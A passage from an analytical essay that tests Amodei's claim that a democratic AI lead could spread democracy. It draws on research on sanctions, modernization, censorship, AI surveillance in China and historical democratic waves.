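The prospect of EU membership never persuaded Mečiar to reform, but it probably helped his opponents, and it gave his successors a reason to persist with reform. The method worked because Slovak voters could still remove their government, which Chinese citizens cannot do. The reward was also unusually large, since members gained access to a huge market, substantial funds and a vote on EU laws. An AI coalition might match the economic value, but Amodei's proposal includes far less political integration.

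Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way studied a wider range of countries in *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010). They followed 35 regimes that held real but unfair elections in the early 1990s to see which had become democratic by 2008. They distinguished Western leverage, a government's vulnerability to outside pressure, from linkage, the density of its country's ties to the West through trade, migration, education, media and organisations. Countries with dense ties nearly always democratized. Where ties were thin, pressure alone often removed one ruler without changing how the next one governed. In Zambia, for example, Kenneth Kaunda agreed under pressure to multiparty elections and lost in 1991, and five years later the new government changed the constitution to bar him from running again.

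This is a problem for the AI strategy, because some ways of gaining leverage reduce linkage. A coalition that stops selling chips to a country, closes its models to that country's users and treats researchers there as a security risk cuts the kinds of ties that Levitsky and Way found most useful. China is also a poor target for leverage in their sense. They expected large economies and nuclear powers to resist pressure easily, and smaller autocracies to resist it too if a powerful patron supported them.

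Thad Dunning's *Conditioning the Effects of Aid* (2004) re-examined data on sub-Saharan Africa and found that foreign aid had a small positive effect on democracy from 1987 to 1997, but none from 1975 to 1986. Dunning argued that Western donors could not convincingly threaten to cut off a government during the Cold War because it might turn to a rival patron, the Soviet Union, and that the threat became believable once Soviet support had gone.

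For smaller autocracies, AI in late 2026 is more like the Cold War than the 1990s. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, Huawei and Alibaba run data centres around the world with models that are cheap and nearly as good as American ones. A ruler who could use those models would have little to fear from being excluded by the coalition. The coalition's leverage over other autocracies therefore depends on the size of its lead over China, and it will have little if Chinese models are good enough for most purposes. Dunning's results suggest that conditions on access would work better if the gap became too wide for Chinese suppliers to fill, though the effect he found was small even after 1987.

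The effect of sanctions on democracy seems to depend on what they demand. *Coercive or Corrosive* (Peksen and Drury, 2010) analysed sanctions from 1972 to 2000 and found that they tended to reduce democracy in the countries they hit. Leaders can blame foreigners for hardship, and they have more reason to repress when they feel threatened. *Are Democratic Sanctions Really Counterproductive?* (von Soest and Wahman, 2015) separated sanctions by their stated aim. Among authoritarian targets from 1990 to 2010, sanctions in general did not raise the level of democracy, but those that explicitly demanded democracy were associated with improvements.

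The two studies cover different periods and define their cases differently, so both could be right. The more hopeful result needs some caution because governments often impose democratic sanctions after a coup or a stolen election, when democracy has just fallen sharply and some recovery might follow anyway. They may also choose targets that look weak. Von Soest and Wahman found that democratic sanctions were associated with a higher chance that the leader or regime would fall, which suggests they work more by weakening rulers than persuading them. Schraeder's account of South Africa, where most of the population wanted the same change as the countries imposing sanctions, fits this pattern.

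Chip controls are meant to protect national security and preserve a lead in AI, and a Chinese leader who allowed free elections has no promise that the controls would end. They do not closely resemble sanctions imposed to promote democracy, so the evidence on sanctions in general is a better guide to their political effects. That evidence gives little reason to expect democratization.

### Whether a ruler could trust the offer

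A ruler who accepts limits on AI becomes weaker relative to the coalition. The coalition could then demand more, including the elections the ruler had refused earlier. The coalition's current leaders may sincerely intend to stop at arms control, but they cannot bind their successors. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) identifies this kind of commitment problem as one reason two states can fail to reach a deal that would leave both better off than fighting.

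Autocrats are likely to remember Libya. In 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up the country's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and relations with the West improved. In 2011 the United States, Britain and other countries bombed his forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him a few months later. Circumstances had changed since 2003, and different leaders in Washington and London made different choices, so the intervention need not have been planned when the deal was made. North Korea's foreign ministry said that year that the disarmament deal had been a way of leaving Libya defenceless.

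In the inequality, the commitment problem lowers *c*. A larger AI lead should raise *B* and *P*, since the coalition would have more to offer and could do more damage. But it would also leave the ruler more exposed after a deal, and so less confident that the coalition would keep its word. If the benefits in the worked example rose from 40 to 60 while the ruler's confidence fell from 50 to 30 percent, the promise would be worth 18 instead of 20. Bauschard warns that China might see an overwhelming American lead as a reason to act before the gap widened further.

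Negotiators can make such promises more believable by exchanging concessions in small steps, delivering benefits early, or letting the weaker side keep some means of defending itself. China could accept limits on military AI and still have its nuclear weapons as a defense, provided AI had not made them useless. The treaty in *AI 2027* avoids the problem by leaving enforcement to an AI that no election can replace. All of these measures would do less for a ruler who agreed to free elections. A government can sometimes rebuild a weapon it has given up, but a ruler who has handed the army and police to an elected successor has very little left to bargain with.

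### Pax Silica and the choice of members

The inequality assumes that the coalition withholds benefits from countries that do not reform. Real coalitions might not do this. The nearest existing group is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It began with seven signatories and had 25 by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the technology policy think tank ITIF. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced that the EU had joined in June.

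Pax Silica's members also include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both ruled by hereditary monarchs. Howell (2026), a British critic of the group, traces it to Amodei's 2024 essay and calls it hypocritical to present a group that includes them as a vehicle for democracies. That criticism applies better to Amodei's language than to Pax Silica, whose declared focus is supply chains. Still, the membership list is evidence of how governments choose partners when AI is at stake.

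The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) concludes that members appear to have been admitted for what they can contribute. Japan and South Korea make semiconductors, Australia has minerals, and Qatar and the Emirates have energy and a lot of money to invest. The think tank expects new members to fill the remaining gaps. The Netherlands, a democracy and the home of ASML, whose machines are essential for making advanced chips, was still declining to sign in April 2026 despite American requests.

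Supporters see the mixture as a strength. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) points out that Israel and Qatar joined within 48 hours of each other, after diplomats had struggled for decades to bring them together. It also argues that once a country builds its digital systems on American chips, cloud services and models, leaving will remain expensive for decades. If so, Pax Silica might encourage peace between its members without making any of them democratic. That cost could also give Washington leverage later, if it were willing to pressure partners whose energy and capital it needs.

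The pattern continued when the United States turned to guarding sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that ten countries signed a declaration in November 2026 against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of such technology. At least three of the signatories, Qatar, the Emirates and India, would not qualify as democracies under V-Dem's criteria. V-Dem classes India as an electoral autocracy.

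A coalition might still be able to insist on democratic reform, despite the example of Pax Silica. The EU did so for decades, and it turned away or delayed applicants that it would have been convenient to admit. But the EU did not depend on Slovakia for anything vital, whereas an AI coalition needs energy, capital and minerals, which autocracies have in plenty. Admitting autocracies also weakens later offers to them. Qatar's rulers already have many of the benefits of membership, so promising them the same benefits in return for free elections would add nothing to *B*. The United States would have to offer more, or threaten to expel a partner that had kept its side of the original bargain.

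## Democratization from within, through prosperity and free information

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggests that AI could help people in autocracies democratize their own countries, whatever their rulers want, as well as giving democracies a lead they could use to bargain with those rulers. AI would make people richer, healthier and better educated, which he expects to weaken support for authoritarian leaders. It would also give them information and advice that their government could not block. His example is Srđa Popović, an activist who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia and has written about how to break a dictator's psychological hold on people. Amodei imagines everyone carrying an AI that is far better at this than Popović.

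### Whether growth creates democracies or only preserves them

In Amodei's "dream scenario", developing economies grow by 20 percent a year. Sub-Saharan Africa starts from about $2,000 per person, so after ten years it would reach

$$2{,}000 \times 1.2^{10} \approx 12{,}400$$

dollars, close to China's present level, which is the comparison Amodei himself uses. But China is still an autocracy.

Rich countries are much more likely than poor ones to be democracies, as the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset pointed out in 1959. This may be because growth turns dictatorships into democracies, or because democracies arise at any level of income but survive mainly in rich countries. In *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997), Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi argued for the second explanation. They followed 135 countries from 1950 to 1990 and calculated how often regimes changed at each level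 of income. Higher income did not reliably bring dictatorships down, and the richest dictatorships were very stable. But higher income made democracies much safer, and no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. Their main comparison considered little besides income.

In *Endogenous Democratization* (2003), Carles Boix and Susan Stokes objected that data starting in 1950 began too late, because most rich countries were already democracies by then and the remaining rich dictatorships were unusual. They extended the data back to the mid-nineteenth century and controlled for oil wealth and for Soviet domination, which had kept fairly prosperous countries such as Czechoslovakia communist. They found that higher income made transitions to democracy more likely and also helped democracies survive, although its effect on transitions was weaker after 1950.

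*Income and Democracy* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors, asks whether countries become more democratic as they grow richer than they used to be. In simplified form, its model is

$$D_{i,t} = \alpha D_{i,t-1} + \gamma Y_{i,t-1} + \delta_i + \mu_t + u_{i,t}$$

Here *D* is the democracy score of country *i* in period *t*, and *Y* is its income. The term *μ* captures changes that affect the whole world at once, *δ* is a separate constant for each country that captures anything about it that stays the same, such as its geography or colonial history, and *u* covers everything else. The effect of income, *γ*, is clearly positive without *δ* but falls to about zero once *δ* is included, in data for 1960 to 2000. Acemoglu and his co-authors concluded that events centuries ago had set some countries on a path to both wealth and democracy.

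This is a demanding test, but forty years may be too short to detect a slow process. Boix reported in 2011 that the effect reappeared in data going back to the nineteenth century, even with a constant for each country. The political scientist Daniel Treisman found in 2015 that higher income favours democracy over 10 to 20 years, largely because richer autocracies tend to open up after a ruler leaves office. Growth probably helps, but much too slowly for a coalition whose lead lasts a year or two.

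China is the hardest case for the hopeful view. Its income per person has risen more than tenfold since 1990, and by most estimates it is now richer than South Korea and Taiwan were when they began to democratize in the late 1980s. One country can't refute a statistical tendency, and China might still democratize after a future succession. But its democratization also matters more to the universal peace argument than any other country's.

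The effect of AI-driven growth on democracy may depend on who receives the money. Boix and Stokes thought development favours democracy because it tends to spread income more evenly, which gives the rich less to fear from poor voters. Oil wealth often has the opposite effect, since a government funded by oil doesn't need much from its people. If AI led to better crops and cheaper medicine, ordinary families would benefit. But if the income came mostly from state-owned data centres, it would be more like oil wealth.

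If Przeworski and Limongi were right, prosperity would still help the argument for universal peace, but by supporting premise 4 (new democracies last) rather than premise 3 (autocracies become democracies).

### What people do with an open internet

The most direct test of free information is in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), where Chen and Yang gave university students in Beijing a tool for bypassing China's censorship. They recruited 1,807 students and set aside the 331 who already used such tools. They randomly chose about two-thirds of the others to receive 18 months' free use of a fast, reliable service that normally cost $25 a month. Independently, they spent four months encouraging about two-thirds of the students, some with the service and some without, to read foreign news.

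Access alone had almost no effect. Only 55 percent of the students who received just the service activated it. Overlooking the message doesn't explain the low rate, since 86 percent of those who won a free video-streaming account activated it within a week. Active users spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, mostly Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but fewer than 5 percent of them regularly visited foreign news sites.

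The encouragement began with two months of newsletters telling students about blocked news sites, which had little effect. For the next two months, the researchers ran four quizzes whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*, and paid $2.50 for each correct answer. Students who had activated the service began to spend an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the site. They kept reading after the payments stopped, and read more in weeks with more censored news. At the end, 23 percent of the students who had received both access and encouragement paid to keep the service.

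They also rated their trust in the central government about 1.6 points lower on a ten-point scale than students who had not read the foreign news, and were more likely to say that China's political system needed fundamental change. In a 2018 draft, Chen and Yang ranked all the students by how closely their knowledge, opinions and plans resembled those of existing users of such tools. The median student with access and encouragement moved up from the 47th percentile to the 55th. These students were no more likely to report joining protests, but the share planning on graduate school abroad was 13.5 percentage points higher than the 21 percent among the others. Uncensored news seems to have made them want to leave rather than confront the government.

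The news also did not spread far. If one student had read about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. Chen and Yang calculated that with so little sharing, censorship could survive even if many more students had free access. But if every student received both access and the encouragement, the whole student population would become informed. Yang drew a practical lesson in an American Economic Association article, saying, "We need to tell people where to look." The calculation assumes that the government would not respond, which is reasonable for an experiment on one or two campuses but not for a foreign campaign. The students, most of them from an elite university, may also differ from other Chinese people.

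East Germany provides a larger and older test. West German television reached most of the country, in the viewers' own language, but hills and distance kept it from most of the Dresden district. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller 2009) used a formerly secret survey of 3,564 mostly young East Germans, carried out within a year of the fall of the Berlin Wall. In the Dresden district, 64 percent of respondents never watched West German television, compared with 2 percent elsewhere. Kern and Hainmueller estimated the effect of watching from the difference in reception between districts, which viewers had not chosen. Simply comparing viewers with non-viewers would be misleading, because people who disliked the regime might have chosen to watch more.

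They found that television raised support for the communist regime by 11 to 15 percent. Viewers were also much happier with how they could spend their free time, which suggests that they watched mostly for entertainment and found life under the regime easier to bear. Other records support this. Within the Dresden district, people in counties without reception applied to emigrate at more than twice the rate of people in counties with at least some reception. In the town of Weissenberg, where residents had put up an illegal satellite dish, local party officials begged the authorities to leave it alone, reporting that attitudes to the regime had improved and that everyone who had applied to leave had withdrawn their application.

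The regime fell anyway, but West German television does not seem to have brought it down. In a later article, Kern compared counties with and without reception during the 1989 revolution and found no sign that the broadcasts had helped the protests spread, according to the political science blog The Monkey Cage (2011). Personal contact with West Germans may have mattered more. After 1972, East Germany made it easier for them to visit some districts than others, and during the transition the districts with fewer restrictions had more protests and gave the communists fewer votes.

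The Beijing and East German results can be reconciled. In both places, people with a choice mainly chose entertainment and useful services. In Beijing, their opinions moved against the government once researchers had paid them to read political news. An uncensored AI could expose people to more political information than television or an open browser, because they might come across it while using the AI for homework, work and medical questions. Something similar happened when China suddenly blocked Instagram in 2014. Chen and Yang cite research showing that many users got around the block and then visited other forbidden sites for the first time. But an AI that people use mostly for fun or practical help could also make life under an autocracy more comfortable, as West German television did.

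### How transitions begin

Widespread discontent isn't enough to remove a government. People also have to act together, and often the ruler has to make a mistake. In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) examined 316 episodes of democratization between 1800 and 2015, using eight definitions of democracy. He asked whether the ruler had chosen democracy for one of the reasons political scientists usually give, such as heading off a revolution, and whether the ruler's mistakes had contributed.

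At least one theory that explains democratization as a deliberate choice probably fitted 22 to 39 percent of cases, depending on the definition. Mistakes probably contributed to between 67 and 85 percent. For example, Augusto Pinochet of Chile overestimated his popularity and lost a vote, Leopoldo Galtieri of Argentina started a war and lost it, and Mikhail Gorbachev introduced reforms that were meant to strengthen the Soviet system but undermined it.

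Treisman counts a choice as a mistake if another feasible option had a better expected result, even if the ruler couldn't have known this. Such choices are easy to find in hindsight. He studied only cases of democratization, so his figures don't show how often similar mistakes leave an autocracy intact. He also makes no general causal claim. Still, the pattern suggests that the bargaining model of leverage, in which a ruler weighs offers and threats, describes only a minority of past transitions.

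It also points to a danger that Amodei's 2024 essay does not discuss. Many of these rulers misjudged how their people felt or how strong their opponents were. AI that monitors public opinion and gives advice could prevent some of those errors. Amodei's 2026 essay does list strategic AI advisers among dangerous tools, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. If better information had prevented half of the mistakes in Treisman's count, a third or more of past transitions might have come later or not at all. But frightened people hide their opinions, so an AI that learned from their public statements could make a ruler overconfident.

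Protest is hard to predict. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why by imagining a crowd of 100 people. One person will riot alone, another will join once one person has started, a third once two have, and so on, up to the last person, who waits for 99. Everyone ends up rioting. But if the second person waits for two others instead of one, the first person riots and nobody follows, although the two crowds have almost identical opinions.

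An AI organizer could help by telling people how many others would join them, or by making the first steps safer. But surveillance targets the people who would act first, and if the police find the first person in time, those who would have followed stay at home. A movement has to get a great many people to trust each other, while the government needs to identify only a few of them early.

### AI as a tool of the ruler

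*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that AI already suppresses protest. The paper matches 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with the facial-recognition systems that local police and security agencies had bought. After unrest, these agencies bought more facial recognition in the next quarter, as well as more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments hired fewer new officers, and a larger share of the new hires had desk jobs.

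Governments buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison of places with more and less of it would not show whether it works. The researchers therefore used differences in the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as rain and thunder affect whether protests break out in a particular place. Weather that favoured unrest had less effect in places with more facial recognition. A one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of police AI cut this effect by about a quarter, and a similar increase in AI and cameras combined cut it by about half. AI that schools, hospitals and other public bodies had bought made no clear difference, which suggests that the result does not simply reflect modern or well-run local governments.

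The estimate for AI alone is fairly uncertain. In two of the four versions of the test, it is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Beraja and colleagues also say that AI is not yet the main reason for China's political stability. But their results concern facial recognition from before 2021, and newer systems can do far more.

The study also weakens the hope that growth and repression will conflict. In this industry, political control helped pay for innovation. Companies that won a police contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, including products for ordinary businesses, and became about three times as likely to start exporting.

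Language models have since made censorship more flexible. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* (2025) describes a system that used a language model to flag posts about subjects like corruption and rural poverty. One example in its data was a story that used the saying "When the tree falls, the monkeys scatter", meaning that followers desert a leader who loses power. A filter that searches for forbidden words would probably miss it. Chinese chatbots also avoid many political topics, so people who rely on them may never discover what is missing. Chen and Yang's results suggest that people's lack of curiosity about censored information protects censorship at least as well as blocking does.

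In the longer run, automation could weaken the causes of democracy. In most theories of deliberate democratization that Treisman reviews, elites shared power because they needed something from ordinary people, such as soldiers for mass armies, or feared a revolution. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues more generally that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for labour, taxes and cooperation, so a state that could get all of this from machines would have less reason to serve them.

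A general strike works because the economy can't run without the strikers. If AI ran the ports, the power stations and most offices, a government could wait the strikers out.

Treisman's count weakens the argument somewhat, since most past transitions were not deliberate bargains. But he also found that up to 49 percent of democratizations followed the ruler's overthrow. Uprisings usually depend on people whose work the state needs and on troops who may refuse to shoot. Automation is still far from replacing all of them, so the risk is in the coming years rather than in 2026. The argument still implies that waiting for prosperity to produce democracy is risky, because the AI that brings prosperity could reduce people's power to demand political change.

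### What an outside coalition could do

A coalition could try to keep AI from an autocracy's police, supply uncensored AI to its public, or both. It is probably too late to keep facial recognition from China, which makes its own and exports it. Beraja and colleagues identified 176 export deals by Chinese facial recognition companies. Chip controls have a better chance of limiting AI surveillance of a whole country's communications, because that would take an enormous amount of computing power. They are more likely to delay such a system than to prevent it, and the government could start by monitoring the few people it considers most dangerous.

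Governments can physically obstruct the supply of information. During the protests of January 2026, Iran's government shut off almost all internet access and tried to jam the Starlink satellite terminals that some people used instead. China has let many censorship-avoiding tools work most of the time, presumably because businesses need them, according to Chen and Yang. It would have much less reason to tolerate a service that foreign governments had openly designed to undermine the Communist Party, and anyone caught with it would be an obvious target for the police.

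The coalition's own security policies are also an obstacle. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China, and American companies have good reason to fear that wider access would help Chinese competitors copy their models. Giving everyone in China access to these models would require partly reversing this policy.

Open-weight models might avoid both problems, because people can run them on their own computers without a connection that the state can cut. In 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of a Chinese DeepSeek model that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. But an offline model has no information about recent events, such as a protest the day before, unless someone supplies it, and it can't put its user in touch with other people.

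The Beijing experiment suggests that the coalition should spend as much effort on getting people interested as on getting past the censors. The quizzes cost at most $10 a student and had a greater effect than 18 months of free access. An AI tutor or medical adviser good enough to attract people on its own merits might have the same effect on many more people, provided it also answered political questions honestly. This is most likely to work in smaller autocracies that buy their surveillance systems abroad and can't easily build a rival service. Even there, it would probably take years, and local people would still have to organize and take the risks themselves.

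## What followed earlier periods of democratic dominance

Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991" because the advantage democracies gained in 1991 did not last. They had gained a similar advantage in 1918 and 1945, and both times the number of democracies rose and later fell. The political scientist Samuel Huntington, who popularized the idea of democratic waves in 1991, counted the democracies at the high and low points of the first two waves, and V-Dem has figures for the third.

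| Year | Point in the wave | Democracies | Share of countries counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | Peak after the First World War | 29 | 45% |
| 1942 | Low point | 12 | 20% |
| 1962 | Peak after the Second World War | 36 | 32% |
| 1973 | Low point | 30 | 25% |
| 2016 | Peak after the Cold War | 95 | 53% |
| 2025 | Latest figure | 87 | 49% |

V-Dem and Huntington define democracy differently, and Huntington left out countries with fewer than a million people, so comparisons are safest within a wave. The totals also understate the number of failures. *Reassessing the Three Waves of Democratization* (Doorenspleet, 2000) explains that Huntington's definition of a wave only requires more transitions to democracy than away from it, so some democracies can fail while the total is still rising.

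The new states of 1918 did worst. In *From the Spring of Nations to the Arab Spring*, Gunitsky (2014) counts more than a dozen in Europe that adopted parliaments, civil liberties and universal suffrage. Poland, Austria, Yugoslavia and the Baltic states had all become autocracies by the mid-1930s. Gunitsky slightly exaggerates when he calls the collapse total, because Finland remained a democracy and Czechoslovakia was still one when Germany dismembered it in 1938 and 1939.

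By 1950 there were between 20 and 30 democracies, with close to 40 percent of the world's people, according to Robert Kagan's essay in Brookings' *Is Democracy in Decline*. From the late 1950s to the early 1970s, Brazil, Argentina, Chile and South Korea were among the countries that turned away from democracy. West Germany and Japan, which the Allies had occupied after World War II, remained democracies.

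### How a rising power spreads its regime

Seva Gunitsky explains these waves by hegemonic shocks, sudden changes in which great powers dominate. *From Shocks to Waves* (2014) and the book *Aftershocks* (2017) argue that a great power that rises quickly spreads its type of regime through coercion, inducement and emulation. Coercion is easier after a major war, because military occupation costs less and seems more legitimate than usual. Gunitsky's main case of inducement is the Marshall Plan, which gave Western Europe large amounts of American aid after 1945. Emulation explains most of the wave after 1918, when the United States did little to promote democracy but other countries copied the winning side.

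The same theory applies to autocracies. The Great Depression damaged the reputation of American democracy, and Germany's recovery under the Nazis made fascism look like a success. After 1945 the Soviet Union imposed communism on Eastern Europe. By this reasoning, a Chinese lead in AI would spread autocracy in the same ways a democratic lead would spread democracy. This is a better reason to want democracies to lead than to expect the results to be permanent.

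### What the statistics show

Gunitsky tested the theory on about 7,000 country-years between 1900 and 2000, a country-year being one country observed in one year. He asked whether countries became more democratic after the United States gained power relative to the other leading states. His main measure of power combines military, industrial and population figures. In simplified form, the model is

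$$D_{i,t} = \beta\,\Delta S_{t-1} + \text{controls} + u_{i,t}$$

Here *D* is the democracy score of country *i* in year *t*, and Δ*S* is the change in the American share of great-power strength the year before. The controls include income, economic growth, the country's past regimes, and how many democracies there are among its neighbours and worldwide.

*Robustness Checks*, the article's statistical appendix, puts *β* at about 2.6 points on the Polity scale. If the American share jumped by ten percentage points in a year, the average country's score would rise by

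$$2.6 \times 0.10 = 0.26$$

The average rise of 0.26 is small because most countries don't change their regime in any given year. It is equivalent to two or three countries in every hundred moving up ten points while the rest stay put. The effect is statistically significant in five of the six versions of the test. Soviet gains went with falls in democracy. When Gunitsky looked at changes over five years, the fall was about twice as large as the rise that went with an equal American gain.

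However, the American share of power in a given year is the same for every country, so the 7,000 observations contain only about a hundred different values of it. Most of the large changes come from three episodes. The results fit the theory well, but other things that happened at the same time could also explain them. In *A Two-Step Theory and Test of Democratic Waves*, Houle, Kayser and Xiang (2014) propose instead that economic crises, which tend to strike many countries at once, bring down autocracies, and that the example of other democracies then affects what replaces them.

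The political scientist Carles Boix reaches a conclusion close to Gunitsky's. In *Democracy, Development, and the International System* (2011), he found that the effect of rising income on democracy depends on who dominates the international system. The share of liberal democracies was lowest when the Holy Alliance, the league of conservative monarchies formed after Napoleon's defeat, was dominant, and highest after the Cold War. Great powers change the resources and strategies of the factions fighting over a client state. In Czechoslovakia, for example, a Soviet-led invasion ended the reformers' plans in 1968.

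Boix's finding is among the most encouraging for the universal peace argument, since it suggests that AI-driven growth would do more for democracy in a world led by democracies. But the effect works through client states, which limits its relevance to China because China is not a client of any other country.

Kevin Narizny's 2012 article on Anglo-American primacy traces modern democracies back to Britain and the United States, which spread their institutions through settlement, colonial rule, victory in war and influence over allies. Gunitsky likewise suspects that democracy's success owed a lot to unusual luck, the rise of two democratic great powers that were partly sheltered from foreign threats. Both accounts imply that it matters who leads in AI, and that everything known about democratic dominance comes from two closely related countries.

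### Why the waves recede

Gunitsky wrote on the book blog Page 99 Test (2017) that failure is "baked" into democratic waves from the start. A hegemonic shock creates strong but temporary pressure to democratize, and some countries give in to it without what they need to stay democratic, such as a strong civil society or a stable economy. He calls this "overstretch" and compares it to a stock market bubble.

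To see why, suppose that ten countries have domestic support for democracy of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. A country becomes a democracy when its domestic support plus foreign pressure reaches 80, and an existing democracy survives if the total is at least 60, because keeping a system is easier than creating one.

| Foreign pressure during the wave | New democracies | Survivors once pressure ends | Failures |
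|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 40 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 60 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

In this example, moderate pressure produces a lasting gain of two democracies. Stronger pressure creates more democracies, but no more of them survive. The example leaves out the possibility that a country builds up support for democracy while the pressure lasts. That possibility is the best reason to want a longer period of dominance.

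In Gunitsky's account, three other things go wrong as the pressure fades. The coalition that overthrew the old regime breaks up once it has to decide on taxes and wages, as happened in Ukraine after the Orange Revolution of 2004. Reformers who see a neighbour succeed try the same thing in countries where they have little chance. Autocrats learn from each other. After Kaunda's defeat in Zambia, African leaders began to advise one another on how to hold elections without losing office.

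Foreign governments usually lose interest in promoting democracy well before they lose the power to do it. In 1905 France delayed loan negotiations with the Russian tsar until he announced democratic reforms, but the great powers later agreed to loans that bypassed Russia's new parliament. By the mid-1990s, observers were already reporting that Western pressure on African governments to hold elections was weakening, even though the United States had no serious military rival. A permanent AI lead would therefore not be enough to make the democratic dominance of 1991 last, because the coalition would also have to keep caring how other countries governed themselves.

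### Fukuyama's thesis and the reversal since 1991

Amodei describes his eternal 1991 as a world in which "Fukuyama's dreams are realized". Francis Fukuyama published "The End of History?" in the summer of 1989, a few months before the Berlin Wall fell. He used "history" to mean the contest between ideas about how best to organize society, and he argued that liberal democracy had no serious rival left now that fascism was dead and communism was dying. He did not claim that every country would soon be a democracy. He thought liberal democracy's victory was still incomplete in practice, and he expected nationalist violence, terrorism and conflict between states to continue in much of the world.

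Only a rival ideal with wide appeal could refute Fukuyama's thesis, so the failure of a democracy does not refute it. The most common type of regime today is the electoral autocracy, whose rulers still hold elections and claim to speak for the people. This suggests that Fukuyama was at least partly right. However, Nord and colleagues report that closed autocracies, which have no multiparty elections for the executive, increased from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025. China's rise has also made one closed autocracy look successful. Even if Fukuyama was entirely right, a ruler can stay in power without offering a better ideal.

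For some years after 2000, observers could reasonably think the third wave's gains had lasted. *The Myth of Democratic Recession* (Levitsky and Way, 2015) rejected the growing consensus that democracy was in retreat, because the number of democracies had looked stable from 2000 to 2013. It also argued that many supposed failures of democracy had never been democracies. Some autocrats in the early 1990s were too poor and weak to rig elections properly, and outsiders mistook their weakness for democratization.

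The number of countries becoming more democratic fell from 73 in 1992 to 18 in 2012, according to Nord and colleagues, and was 18 again in 2025. The number becoming less democratic reached a record 50 in 2021 and was 44 in 2025. Those 44 countries had 41 percent of the world's people. The count includes only countries whose score for electoral democracy fell by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, usually over several years. Some of the 44, such as Italy and Britain, are still democracies despite the drop.

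The size of the decline depends on how V-Dem averages its liberal democracy index.

| Average weighted by | Fall from its peak | Now back to the level of |
|---|---|---|
| Country (all equal) | 10% since 2012 | 1995 |
| Population | 30% since 2003 | 1978 |
| Economic output | Over 36% since 2000 | The lowest in more than 50 years |

Economic output is the most relevant weight for a strategy based on leverage, because rich democracies have to pay for the inducements. The recent sharp drop in the average weighted by output comes mainly from the United States.

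The reversal has not undone the whole wave, since there were 36 democracies in 1975 and there are 87 now. The losses after each peak have also become smaller. The number of democracies fell by 59 percent between 1922 and 1942, by 17 percent between 1962 and 1973, and by 8 percent between 2016 and 2025, though the latest decline may not be over. 1991 could count as a success if the goal were only to have more democracies, but the universal peace argument depends on all of them lasting, and none of the three waves came close to that.

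### How far an AI lead would resemble 1991

An AI lead could be a bigger advantage than any the United States had after the Cold War. Gunitsky's theory implies that bigger shocks have bigger effects. Japan's defeat of Russia in 1905, for example, encouraged revolutions in Iran, the Ottoman Empire and China, but these spread slowly, partly because Russia's weakness was limited and brief. If powerful AI did for a coalition what Amodei expects, the coalition could offer much more than the Marshall Plan did, and for longer. So far, though, the lead is four months to a year, while American primacy lasted for decades.

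The way the Soviet Union fell is a more serious problem for the analogy. In a debate with Gunitsky in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22* (Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues, 2019), Kyle Lascurettes points out that on Gunitsky's own measure Soviet power declined only slightly between 1985 and 1988, and fell most steeply between 1990 and 1992, after communist governments in Eastern Europe had collapsed. The regime changes seem to have helped cause the loss of power, whereas the theory says that loss of power causes regime change. Gunitsky accepts that Soviet reforms caused the shock, but he argues that it affected other countries in much the same way as in earlier cases.

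The third wave of democratization began while the Soviet Union was still a superpower. Larry Diamond writes in *Democracy's Arc* that a quarter of states were democracies in 1974 and about 40 percent were at the end of 1988.

Outside pressure did play a part. The Soviet Union was falling behind the West economically and technologically, and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms were an attempt to catch up. A democratic lead in AI might give a future Chinese leader a similar reason to reform. But Gorbachev's reforms backfired, and Xi Jinping has repeatedly held up the Soviet collapse as a warning to his party.

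Eastern Europe's communist governments fell so quickly because they had depended on the threat of Soviet intervention, which Gorbachev withdrew. China's government relies on its own army and police. The events of 1989 are therefore a good precedent for what might happen to small autocracies if their patron stopped protecting them, but not for making the patron democratic. Russia, the great power that lost the Cold War, is an autocracy again.

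A very large AI lead could weaken the motive for promoting democracy. In his reply to Hyde and colleagues, Gunitsky suggests that a dominant power does most to reshape other countries when it feels threatened and faces few constraints, as the United States did after 1945. After 1991 it faced even fewer constraints but also far fewer threats, so it had less reason to make a large effort. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American leaders felt threatened again and began to impose new governments by force. A coalition with an overwhelming lead in AI might feel as safe as the United States did in the 1990s, unless it feared that its rivals would catch up.

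## Democracy imposed from outside

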